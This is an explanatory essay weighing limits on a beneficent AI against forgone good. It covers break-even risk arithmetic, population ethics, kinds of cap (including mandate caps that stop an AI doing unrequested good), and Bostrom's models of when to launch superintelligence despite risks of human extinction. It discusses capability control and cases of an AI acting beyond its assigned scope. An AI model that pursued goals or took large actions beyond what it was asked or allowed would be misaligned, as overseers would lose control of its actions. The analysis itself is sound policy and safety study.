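# Should a Beneficent AI Be Limited to Modest Improvements? The Cost of Forgone Good and the Risk of Error

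## What it means to cap an AI that does good

A beneficent AI is an artificial intelligence whose purpose is to make people's lives better. A *cap* is a limit its developers place on how it does this. They might let it improve lives only up to a certain level, only slowly, only through changes that people could later reverse, or only where somebody has asked for help. Critics object that caps prevent good the AI could do, such as giving people now alive longer and better lives and perhaps making immense numbers of good lives possible later on. Defenders answer that a powerful system will sometimes be wrong about what is good or how to bring it about, and that some of the mistakes it might make can't be undone.

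Suppose a health ministry uses an AI to plan its services, and the AI can carry out one of two plans. The modest plan will certainly add 10,000 healthy life-years (years of one person's life in good health). The ambitious plan will add 100,000 if it works and lose 1 million if it fails. In this example, capping the AI means instructing it to stick to the modest plan, and most of the disagreement about caps comes up in deciding whether the ministry should do so.

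That depends on how likely the ambitious plan is to fail, and the usual way to bring the likelihood in is to compare expected values. The expected value of a plan is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the probability of failure, the ambitious plan has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 1,000, in thousands of life-years. Setting this equal to the modest plan's sure 10 gives the break-even point:

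100 − 1,100*p* = 10

*p* = (100 − 10) / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 8.2%

The ambitious plan is better in expectation than the modest one only if its risk of failure is below that figure. At a 5% risk, the ambitious plan is worth 95 − 50 = 45 thousand life-years, far more than the modest plan's 10 thousand. At a 10% risk, it is worth 90 − 100 = −10 thousand, so the ministry would do better with no plan at all than with the ambitious one.

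The same calculation works for any numbers. If *G* is the gain if the ambitious plan works, *L* is the loss if it fails and *M* is the sure gain from the modest plan, the break-even probability of failure is (*G* − *M*) / (*G* + *L*). Small differences in the estimates of these values can change the result a lot.

| Gain if it works (thousands) | Loss if it fails (thousands) | Sure gain from the modest plan (thousands) | Break-even risk of failure |
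|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 49.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 4.5% |

Cutting the possible loss to a tenth has almost the same effect as multiplying the possible gain by ten, so two people who agree about how often the AI makes mistakes can still disagree about the cap. If the gain keeps growing while the loss stays fixed, the break-even risk approaches 100%, and almost any gamble looks worth taking. But if a failure would destroy every later chance of getting the gain, the loss includes that gain. Once *L* is at least as large as *G*, the break-even risk stays below 50%, however large the gain.

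People also have to decide how much better one outcome is than another, not just rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If being dry but encumbered scores 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected score, 5 to 4. If the scores are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected score, 4.4 to 4. Similarly, everyone at the ministry may agree that success is better than the modest plan and that the modest plan is better than failure, but they still have to say by how much.

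### How far to trust the break-even figure

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version, which Pauker and Kassirer devised for doctors who must decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. If we replace "the patient has the disease" with "the ambitious plan works", *B* is 100 − 10 = 90 and *H* is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. The plan then needs a 91.8% chance of success, which is the same threshold as the 8.2% risk of failure calculated earlier.

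Doctors have not widely adopted the formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have often looked implausibly far from the ones doctors use in practice, and one of their remedies is to let patients weigh harms and benefits differently. The ministry could do the same. If it gives a harm it causes twice the weight of a benefit it passes up, the break-even risk falls from 8.2% to about 4.3%. Whether it should use that weighting is a moral question that the arithmetic can't settle.

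Expected value is the prevailing standard for rational choice, but the companion article on its rivals, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) series, lists four challenges to the standard itself: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities are probably the most awkward for the ministry. If its experts can only say that the risk of failure is between 2% and 15%, the break-even point falls inside their range and the formula can't settle which option is better. A planner who is averse to risk might also take the sure 10 thousand, even knowing that a gamble with a 5% risk of failure is worth more on average. So 8.2% is best used as a reference point for seeing which assumption drives a disagreement.

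### What a cap costs, and to whom

Economists call what the ministry gives up an opportunity cost, which Econlib, an online economics reference, defines as the value of the next-best alternative use of a resource. Someone who sees a film instead of reading a book pays for the ticket and also gives up the pleasure of the book.

Health planners judge a treatment partly by how much good the same money could do elsewhere, which can lead to uncomfortable conclusions. In *Supporting the development of a health benefits package in Malawi*, Ochalek, Revill and colleagues (2018) measured health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where averting one DALY means saving roughly one year of healthy life. They estimated that an extra $61 of health spending in Malawi would avert one DALY. In their illustrative figures, antiretroviral treatment for children with HIV cost $892 per DALY averted. The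 treatment does good, but the same $892 would have averted more than 14 DALYs if spent at the $61 rate, so they recorded the treatment as a large net loss of health. Critics of caps similarly object that an AI can do real good every day and still leave much of its ability unused.

The complaint is easy to overstate, though. Suppose the risk of failure is 5%. The option the ministry gives up is then worth 45 thousand life-years in expectation, and the modest plan gives it 10 thousand, so the cap leaves it 35 thousand worse off. It does not lose 100 thousand, because success was never guaranteed. At a 10% risk, the ministry loses nothing by accepting the cap, because the gamble is worth less than the modest plan.

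All of this assumes that every life-year counts the same, whoever lives it. Philosophers disagree about that. On an *impersonal* view, good lives count in favour of an outcome even if the people living them would otherwise never exist. On a *person-affecting* view, what matters is how a choice affects people who exist now or who will exist regardless of the choice. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the second view, that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people".

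Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, shows how far apart the two can come. A donor has $4,500. Given to a malaria charity, it will save a child who goes on to live another 70 good years. Given to a group that works against nuclear war, it will raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would mean a hundred quadrillion future lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years, and on a simple impersonal count it wins by ten to one. Most person-affecting views give those 700 years little or no weight, since nearly all of them would go to people who need never exist. (Thornley ends up on the impersonal side, for reasons to do with personal identity.)

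The choice of view also changes the ministry's calculation. Suppose that 60 thousand of the ambitious plan's 100 thousand life-years would go to children who will be born only if the plan succeeds, while the possible loss would fall entirely on people already alive. A planner who counts only existing people would then count a gain of 40 thousand, and the break-even risk would drop from 8.2% to (40 − 10) / (40 + 1,000), or 2.9%. Some person-affecting views also count a miserable new life fully against an outcome but give a happy new life no weight, which gives people who hold them a further reason for caution about plans that change who is born.

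People can oppose caps on person-affecting grounds and favour them on impersonal grounds. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) argues from the interests of existing people that high risks are often worth accepting for much longer lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) argues that anyone who counts all possible future lives should care far more about safety than speed.

### Four kinds of cap

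People who argue about "limiting" a beneficent AI often have different limits in mind. There are at least four, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

A *level cap* stops improvement once lives are good enough. The ministry might tell its AI to raise healthy life expectancy to 80 and then stop. If the cap is permanent, everyone who will ever live there forgoes any gain beyond that. The larger the possible improvements, the worse this looks, so a level cap is more open than other caps to the objection that it is wasteful.

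A *rate cap* limits how fast things may improve but sets no final ceiling. If the AI may add no more than 10 thousand life-years a year, the country can still eventually reach any level of health. It loses the good that would have come sooner, which mainly harms people who die while they wait. The complaint on behalf of the old and the ill is therefore strong, and much stronger than one on behalf of distant generations, who may reach the same level of health a little later.

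A *step cap* forbids changes that are too large or too hard to undo. The AI may run a pilot scheme in one district but may not rebuild the national health service in a single move. Little good is lost if small steps can achieve the same result, but a great deal is lost if they can't, as with an insurance scheme that works only if the whole country joins at once. The requirement that changes be reversible has to apply to the AI's policies and not to their benefits, because a ministry wants to be able to reverse a policy that turns out badly, but nobody wants to be able to reverse a saved life.

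Researchers have found it hard to say precisely what a small step is. One suggestion in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) is to describe the world with a huge number of well-chosen variables and permit only actions that barely change them. An AI under that rule might be harmless but useless, so the paper also proposes deliberate exceptions that allow one specific large effect. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, include the exception in the goal itself, which is for the AI to achieve its task while doing as little else in the world as possible. An AI that cured a disease and changed nothing else could satisfy this. The goal limits side effects but not the size of the good that people ask for, provided they can describe it well enough beforehand.

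A *mandate cap* lets the AI pursue only the good that somebody has asked it to do. If a ministry asks for a vaccination schedule, the AI does not also repair the region's bad wells. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for instance, treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues instead for some unrequested help. How much good a mandate cap forgoes depends on what people think to ask for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that confining AI to well-scoped tasks forgoes little, because jobs such as curing diseases demand deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. That seems right for problems people already know about. It is less clear for problems nobody has noticed, although letting the AI point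 out the bad wells and wait for an answer would remove much of the difficulty.

Any of the four can be permanent or temporary, and this may matter more than the choice among them. At the 5% risk of failure, the ministry loses 35 thousand life-years under a permanent cap. Suppose it instead waits five years before going ahead, and the gain shrinks from 100 to 80 thousand because some of the people the plan would have helped have died. The ambitious plan is then worth 76 − 50 = 26 thousand. Even if nobody learned anything during the wait, the loss from the temporary cap is 19 thousand life-years instead of 35 thousand, leaving aside any good the modest plan did in the meantime.

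Waiting can be worthwhile if people do learn something in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and five years of testing bring it down to 2%. Going ahead at once is worth −10 thousand. After the testing, the plan is worth a little over 58 thousand, even with the smaller gain, compared with 10 thousand for keeping to the modest plan forever. So the argument that a permanent cap wastes most of what an AI could do for people largely doesn't apply to a temporary one. A critic could reply that the ministry may never get round to lifting the temporary cap.

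### Aims and capability

Capping what an AI aims at is different from limiting what it can do. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*, a short reference entry that draws on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes motivation selection, which influences what an AI wants to do, from capability control, which restricts what it can do. One form of motivation selection is "domesticity". *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's summary of the same book, explains that a domestic AI has goals that limit the range of things it would interfere with, however able it is. The ministry's AI might be fully capable of the ambitious plan but have no goal that calls for it.

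If the ministry caps the AI's aims, the AI keeps its abilities, so lifting the cap may take only a new instruction, but a flaw in the cap leaves a very capable system unrestrained. If developers never build those abilities, less can go wrong, but changing course later could take years of research. A cap on aims also has to cover the means as well as the target, because a modest target doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. One participant in the reading group recalled Bostrom's warning that even an AI told to make exactly ten paperclips might fill the universe with computing equipment.

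The distinction also limits what some well-known arguments show. Bostrom's 2026 paper is about when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, so it mainly concerns limits on capability. A superintelligent AI under a mandate cap might still deliver much of the benefit the paper describes if it were asked to cure the diseases of old age. The case against delaying such a system is therefore a case against capping it only if the cap would keep those cures from people.

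Some critics of caps argue on behalf of people alive today, who could die before slow improvements reach them. Others argue on behalf of future generations, who could be enormously numerous. Some defenders would stop once lives are good enough, an approach called satisficing. Others prefer an unending series of small gains, which the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopia, and still others want a cap only until people understand the risks better. Critics and defenders disagree about how much better human lives can become, how often the pursuit of more good backfires, and whether anyone will manage to lift a cap once it is in place.

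## The case against a cap for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or roughly 62 million a year. If a beneficent AI could cure most of what kills them, more people would die under any cap that delayed the cures. A rate cap that delayed them by five years could lead to the deaths of some 300 million people who would otherwise have lived to receive the cures.

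Bostrom makes this argument at length in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves out possibilities that most people would find outlandish, such as that we live in a simulation.

Bostrom compares rapid AI development to surgery, whereas its opponents have compared it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. Without an operation, a patient with severe heart disease may have months to live, with a small chance of a fatal attack each day. Operating carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Bostrom argues that humanity, like this patient, has no safe option. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies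 that everyone now alive will also die without it.

### A break-even risk of 97%

In the simplest version of the argument, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom supposes that medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

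(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97.1%

Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise average life expectancy, from 40 years to 140.

The ministry's break-even formula gives the same answer. Success gains 1,360 years per person, failure loses 40, and never launching gains nothing, so the break-even risk is 1,360 / 1,400, or about 97%. The ministry could tolerate only an 8.2% risk because its ambitious plan might lose ten times what it might gain. Here the possible gain is 34 times the possible loss, but only because the loss includes just the remaining years of people now alive.

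Bostrom also gives a general condition. Let *m*₀ be a person's annual chance of dying without superintelligence and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Someone who faces the same chance of death *m* every year can expect to live 1/*m* more years, so life is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ without a launch and *q*₁/*m*₁ after a successful one. Launching is better in expectation if

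*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁) / (*q*₁ · *m*₀)

| Remaining life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The lower row shows that the argument doesn't depend on near-immortality. Even if AI added just 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk of killing everyone would be one in three.

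Published estimates of the danger are mostly lower than that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, collects several. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Someone who accepts such figures and cares only about the expected life-years of existing people should prefer launching now to never launching.

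The break-even risk is lower when the alternative is a capped AI rather than no AI. If a capped AI could safely raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk for removing the cap would be 1 − 60/1,400, or 95.7%. It would be 50% if the capped AI could reach 700 years, and about 7% at 1,300 years. The argument against a cap is therefore very strong if the cap blocks most cures, but weak if it allows most of them.

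### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom models this by letting the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. But people have a 2.5% chance (one in 40) of dying during that year, and since a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, the loss from waiting is also about 2 points. Because the gain and loss are so close, the best wait is only about eight months.

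In the model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*), where *k* is the rate of safety progress (0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). In this example, that threshold is 18.6%.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
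| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, rebuilt the model and found the error.) Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is slow but still making progress. If the research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting brings little benefit.

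The model overstates the loss from waiting, though. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right life expectancy, but it would mean some 200 million deaths in the first year among the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.75%, because most people with decades left to live are unlikely to die soon. With a death rate of 1%, which allows for some aging during the wait, the risk at which to launch under the same rule falls from 18.6% to about 8%, and the best wait in the 20% example rises from eight months to more than eight years. This considerably weakens the case for hurrying, although the break-even figure of 97% doesn't change, since it depends only on life expectancy.

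### Discounting, quality of life and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last. The table shows how they change the best waiting time for four combinations of initial risk and yearly safety progress.

| Model | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 80% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | At once | 14.3 years |
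| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after success also twice as good | At once | 6.7 years | At once | 27.1 years |
| Diminishing returns to life-years as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in present terms, while an ordinary 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the break-even risk for launching now instead of never from 97% to 44%. The paper's 97% figure therefore depends on caring as much about a year of life in the year 3000 as about next year.

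A better quality of life after success, by contrast, favors launching sooner, but only up to a point. With 3% discounting and 10% yearly safety progress, immediate launch is best at any risk up to about 15% if life afterwards is no better than now, 25% if it is twice as good and 32% if it is ten times as good. However good life becomes, this threshold never exceeds about 34%, because waiting raises a person's chance of dying before the launch and lowers their chance of dying in it. Either death would mean missing the better life, so improving that life raises the stakes equally on both sides.

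An extra ten years may mean more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Allowing for this generally lengthens the wait before launch, though the planner in the model is still very bold by most people's standards. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this more cautious planner launches when the chance of killing everyone is still 20.6%. If safety research halves the risk every year, the planner launches at about 4%.

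The column for a 50% risk and 1% progress shows the danger of relying on any one of these results. The best wait goes from nothing to 29 years, back to nothing, and then to 4.4 years as the assumptions change, none of which is unreasonable. When safety progress is slow, the argument based on existing people's interests can support either rushing ahead or waiting a generation.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

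Safety research may go faster once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two phases, one before anyone has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he doesn't distinguish sharply from superintelligence) and one in which it exists but its makers hold it back from general use. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the second phase and 25% a year for the year after that. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that.

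In the first of these scenarios, if the risk is 20% when the second phase begins, the best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to collect the fast early gains and roughly halve the risk. At an initial risk of 5% the best pause is 3.6 months, and at 80% it is 6.3 years. He also lets the planner speed up the first phase. If AGI is ten years away and the risk is 20%, the best plan is to skip the ten years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It amounts to a temporary cap that developers should impose late.

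The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a rapid takeoff in AI abilities and finds, under its main assumptions, that early months of pause are worth more than late ones. A month's pause at the start removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard (a measure of risk added up over time), but a pause that begins after about 16 months does more harm than good. By then the existing AI is already dangerous to live with, and most of the danger that new knowledge could have prevented has passed. Later months of pause can be worth more than early ones if stronger AI makes safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects. But he chose his rates of progress for illustration, so they can't show which pattern is correct.

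Researchers can also test a system to find out how dangerous it is. In a further model, Bostrom supposes that the planner does not know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The planner launches earlier if the system passes and later if it fails. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, the average launch comes two years sooner, at a slightly higher risk. The planner does better with tests in both scenarios because it can spend more time on dangerous systems and less on safe ones. This supports a cap that developers lift based on evidence instead of on a fixed date, provided they act on what the tests find.

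He does not recommend a particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways an attempt to pause could go wrong. For instance, work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a short pause might become a permanent ban.

### Who bears the cost of delay

People who are old or ill have the most to lose from waiting. Under the basic timing rule, if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who can expect to live five more years does best if the launch happens at once, while someone who can expect 60 more does best if it happens in just under 13 years. By then, the first person would have only about an 8% chance of still being alive. A rate cap that seems sensibly cautious to a healthy 25-year-old may therefore mean that a grandparent dies before the benefits arrive.

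People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. Bostrom argues that this strengthens the case for an earlier launch on a *prioritarian* view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. He also points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, so their youth may not be a reason to prefer waiting.

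One could reply that someone who has had about 70 good years has had a full life, and that further years add little. This view would shift concern towards the young, who might lose their normal lifespan in a failed launch, and would make the best delay before launch much longer. Bostrom answers that extra years at 80 seem less valuable mainly because of the illness and loneliness that often come with them, and that better medicine would change this. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds valued their remaining time so highly that they would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

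The argument on behalf of the poor depends on their receiving the benefits. Suppose a successful launch gives 1,400 years to a tenth of the world's people and leaves everyone else with 40. Average life expectancy is then 176 years, and the break-even risk is still 77%. But the excluded nine-tenths gain no years, so any risk of death from the launch makes them worse off. Several forum commenters raised this worry, and Bostrom's paper sets aside most questions about who would get the treatments.

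### Paying for safety with money instead of time

Leaving out future generations doesn't always favor taking more risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, also counts only people now alive, yet concludes that they should spend very large sums on safety. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000). During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

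In the model, people decide how much of their income to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction some years away. If *s* is the share of income they spend, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income.

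Jones's main calculation assumes that the risk is 1% and ten years away, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Caring about one future generation the size of the present one raises the best share in the main calculation from 15.8% to 29.5%.

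Jones and Bostrom differ so much in emphasis mainly because people in their models give up different things for safety. Jones assumes that AI is coming and that people can make it safer by consuming less, and well-off people value their last few per cent of consumption far less than their lives. In Bostrom's models, people make AI safer by waiting, and some of them die while they wait. Temperament doesn't explain the difference, since Jones found in an earlier paper, from 2024, that quite large risks could be worth running for the benefits of AI if it also reduced mortality.

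The two results are consistent. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, and more money for research makes it fall by 50% a year instead of 10%. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait then shrinks from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 3.4%. People alive today would have good reason to pay for that, even if they cared about nobody else. A cap that leaves people with less luxury than they could have had is a small sacrifice, like Jones's spending, while a cap that delays a cancer treatment causes deaths.

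### Consent, children and the survival of humanity

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks the idea that expected years of good life are what existing people want. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would reject even 1%. That is a guess and not a survey result, but it does show how much the models assume. He adds that many people alive today, himself included, care about future generations, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. (He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.)

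*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) makes a similar point with a taxi ride. The driver offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and the two family members in the back seat. Any sane passenger would refuse. Bostrom could agree, because a 1% risk of death for someone with 40 years left is an expected loss of almost five months of life, far more than the five minutes saved. The example works better as an argument about consent, because nobody can opt out of the launch of a superintelligence, whereas the driver asks the passengers first and a heart patient can refuse surgery.

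People who die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that delaying a cure only fails to provide a benefit, since we don't blame a scientist who retires a year before they would have made a discovery. Another replied that someone who forces a surgeon to stop operating does harm the patient. If that distinction is sound, it matters who imposes a cap. A company that limits its own AI is more like the retiring scientist, while a government that forbids a willing company to offer a cure is more like the person stopping the surgeon.

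Another forum objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the share of people who die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch is worthwhile under the simple model, though almost everyone would find it monstrous. Yet this launch is in one way better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could carry on the human race.

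Bostrom answered that he meant the simple model to show only when life expectancy goes up, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery leads to very unequal outcomes. These are fair replies, but in making them he concedes that the break-even figure can't settle what anyone should do. The commenter also pointed out that the later models face the same problem at lower percentages. In expected life-years, launching at a 20% risk is the same as killing one person in five for the benefit of the rest. The objection has much less force at a risk of one in a million, which societies routinely accept for smaller benefits.

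The surgery comparison also leaves out the effect on other people. A patient who dies on the operating table may leave children behind. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a study of how the risk of death affects people's patience, having children partly offsets the risk of one's own death but can't offset the risk of extinction. Bostrom says that concern for family roughly cancels out, because the old want their grandchildren to be safe and the young want their grandparents to be cured in time. That seems plausible for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish that humanity should continue, which he leaves for a separate analysis.

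Even a modest version of that wish delays the launch considerably. The commenter who found the error in the table also calculated the effect of people being willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Every launch in the basic table is delayed by at least four years.

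How strongly people hold this wish is uncertain. Some forum commenters pointed to nuclear-waste rules that cover centuries to come. Others cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest terms did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and offers the paper as one part of a more complex moral view. His 2003 paper shows how different the answer is when future generations count in full.

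### How soon the cures would arrive

All of this assumes that a successful launch lowers the death rate immediately. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* optimistically forecasts what Häggström summarises as a century of scientific progress in a decade. Even at that speed, many of the treatments would arrive years after the AI that made them possible. Bostrom himself notes that new medicines have to go through long clinical trials and then reach enough people to affect the world's death rate, though he is writing there about AI that falls just short of AGI.

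If people value all future years equally, a 20-year wait for the treatments lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 95%, because those who survive the wait still gain so much. With 3% discounting, the break-even risk falls from 44% with no wait to 31% with a ten-year wait and 21% with a 20-year one. The last figure is within the range Amodei has given for the chance of catastrophe. A wait also weakens the argument made on behalf of the very old, because someone expected to live five more years has only about a 14% chance of surviving a ten-year wait.

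AI may also speed up some parts of medical research much more than others. Researchers designed Covid-19 vaccines very quickly, for instance, but testing, manufacturing and distributing them took far longer. If AI makes ideas for treatments plentiful, trials become the bottleneck. A very capable AI might ease that bottleneck too, by designing better trials, predicting side effects and organising drug manufacture. But even that AI would have to wait 30 years to know whether a treatment for ageing works over that period, unless a reliable short-term measure can predict the long-term result.

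The number of lives lost because of a cap therefore depends on which stage of medicine it slows down. While hospitals are short of trial capacity, a cap that slows drug discovery may lead to few deaths, because the new drugs would have had to wait for trials anyway. A cap that stopped AI from helping to run trials could lead to many more.

If a capped AI can deliver some of the cures itself, people have more reason to be patient about everything else. Bostrom works through a case in which the death rate drops to that of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch. In the two-phase scenario with AGI already available and a 50% risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is without superintelligence, although it could change his conclusions considerably. Bostrom agreed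 that advances in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, and thought that AI short of superintelligence might help bring them about.

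## The case against a cap from future generations

A beneficent AI might also affect how many people ever live, for example by helping humanity to settle other star systems. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying that settlement. His figures make even a brief delay look appalling, but he also uses them to argue for putting safety first.

### What a second of delay costs

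Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to hold about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could build a planet-sized computer at each star and run human minds on it:

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind = 10³⁸ minds

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay prevents 10³⁸ possible lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so that is around 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

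Human minds may never be able to run on computers, so Bostrom repeats the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star. That gives 10²³ people at a time and a loss of more than 10¹³ lives for each second of delay. Even on this lower estimate, the loss per second is a hundred times the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

This should trouble not only utilitarians but anyone who thinks a good life doesn't count for less because many other people also live well, or because it comes later. Bostrom adds that much the same conclusion follows even if this is true of only a significant part of what matters.

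### Why safety outweighs speed

Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. A late start therefore sacrifices only a tiny fraction of the good that extinction would prevent entirely. Bostrom says that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", and estimates that lowering it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

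A horizon of about a billion years is enough to produce his figure. Let *T* be the number of years for which the stars stay usable, *P* the probability that humanity reaches them, and Δ the amount by which a delay of *d* years raises that probability. The delay is worthwhile if

(*P* + Δ) × (*T* − *d*) > *P* × *T*

*d* < Δ × *T* / (*P* + Δ)

If *T* is a billion years, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years when the delay raises *P* from 99% to 100%, and 12.3 million years when it raises *P* from 80% to 81%.

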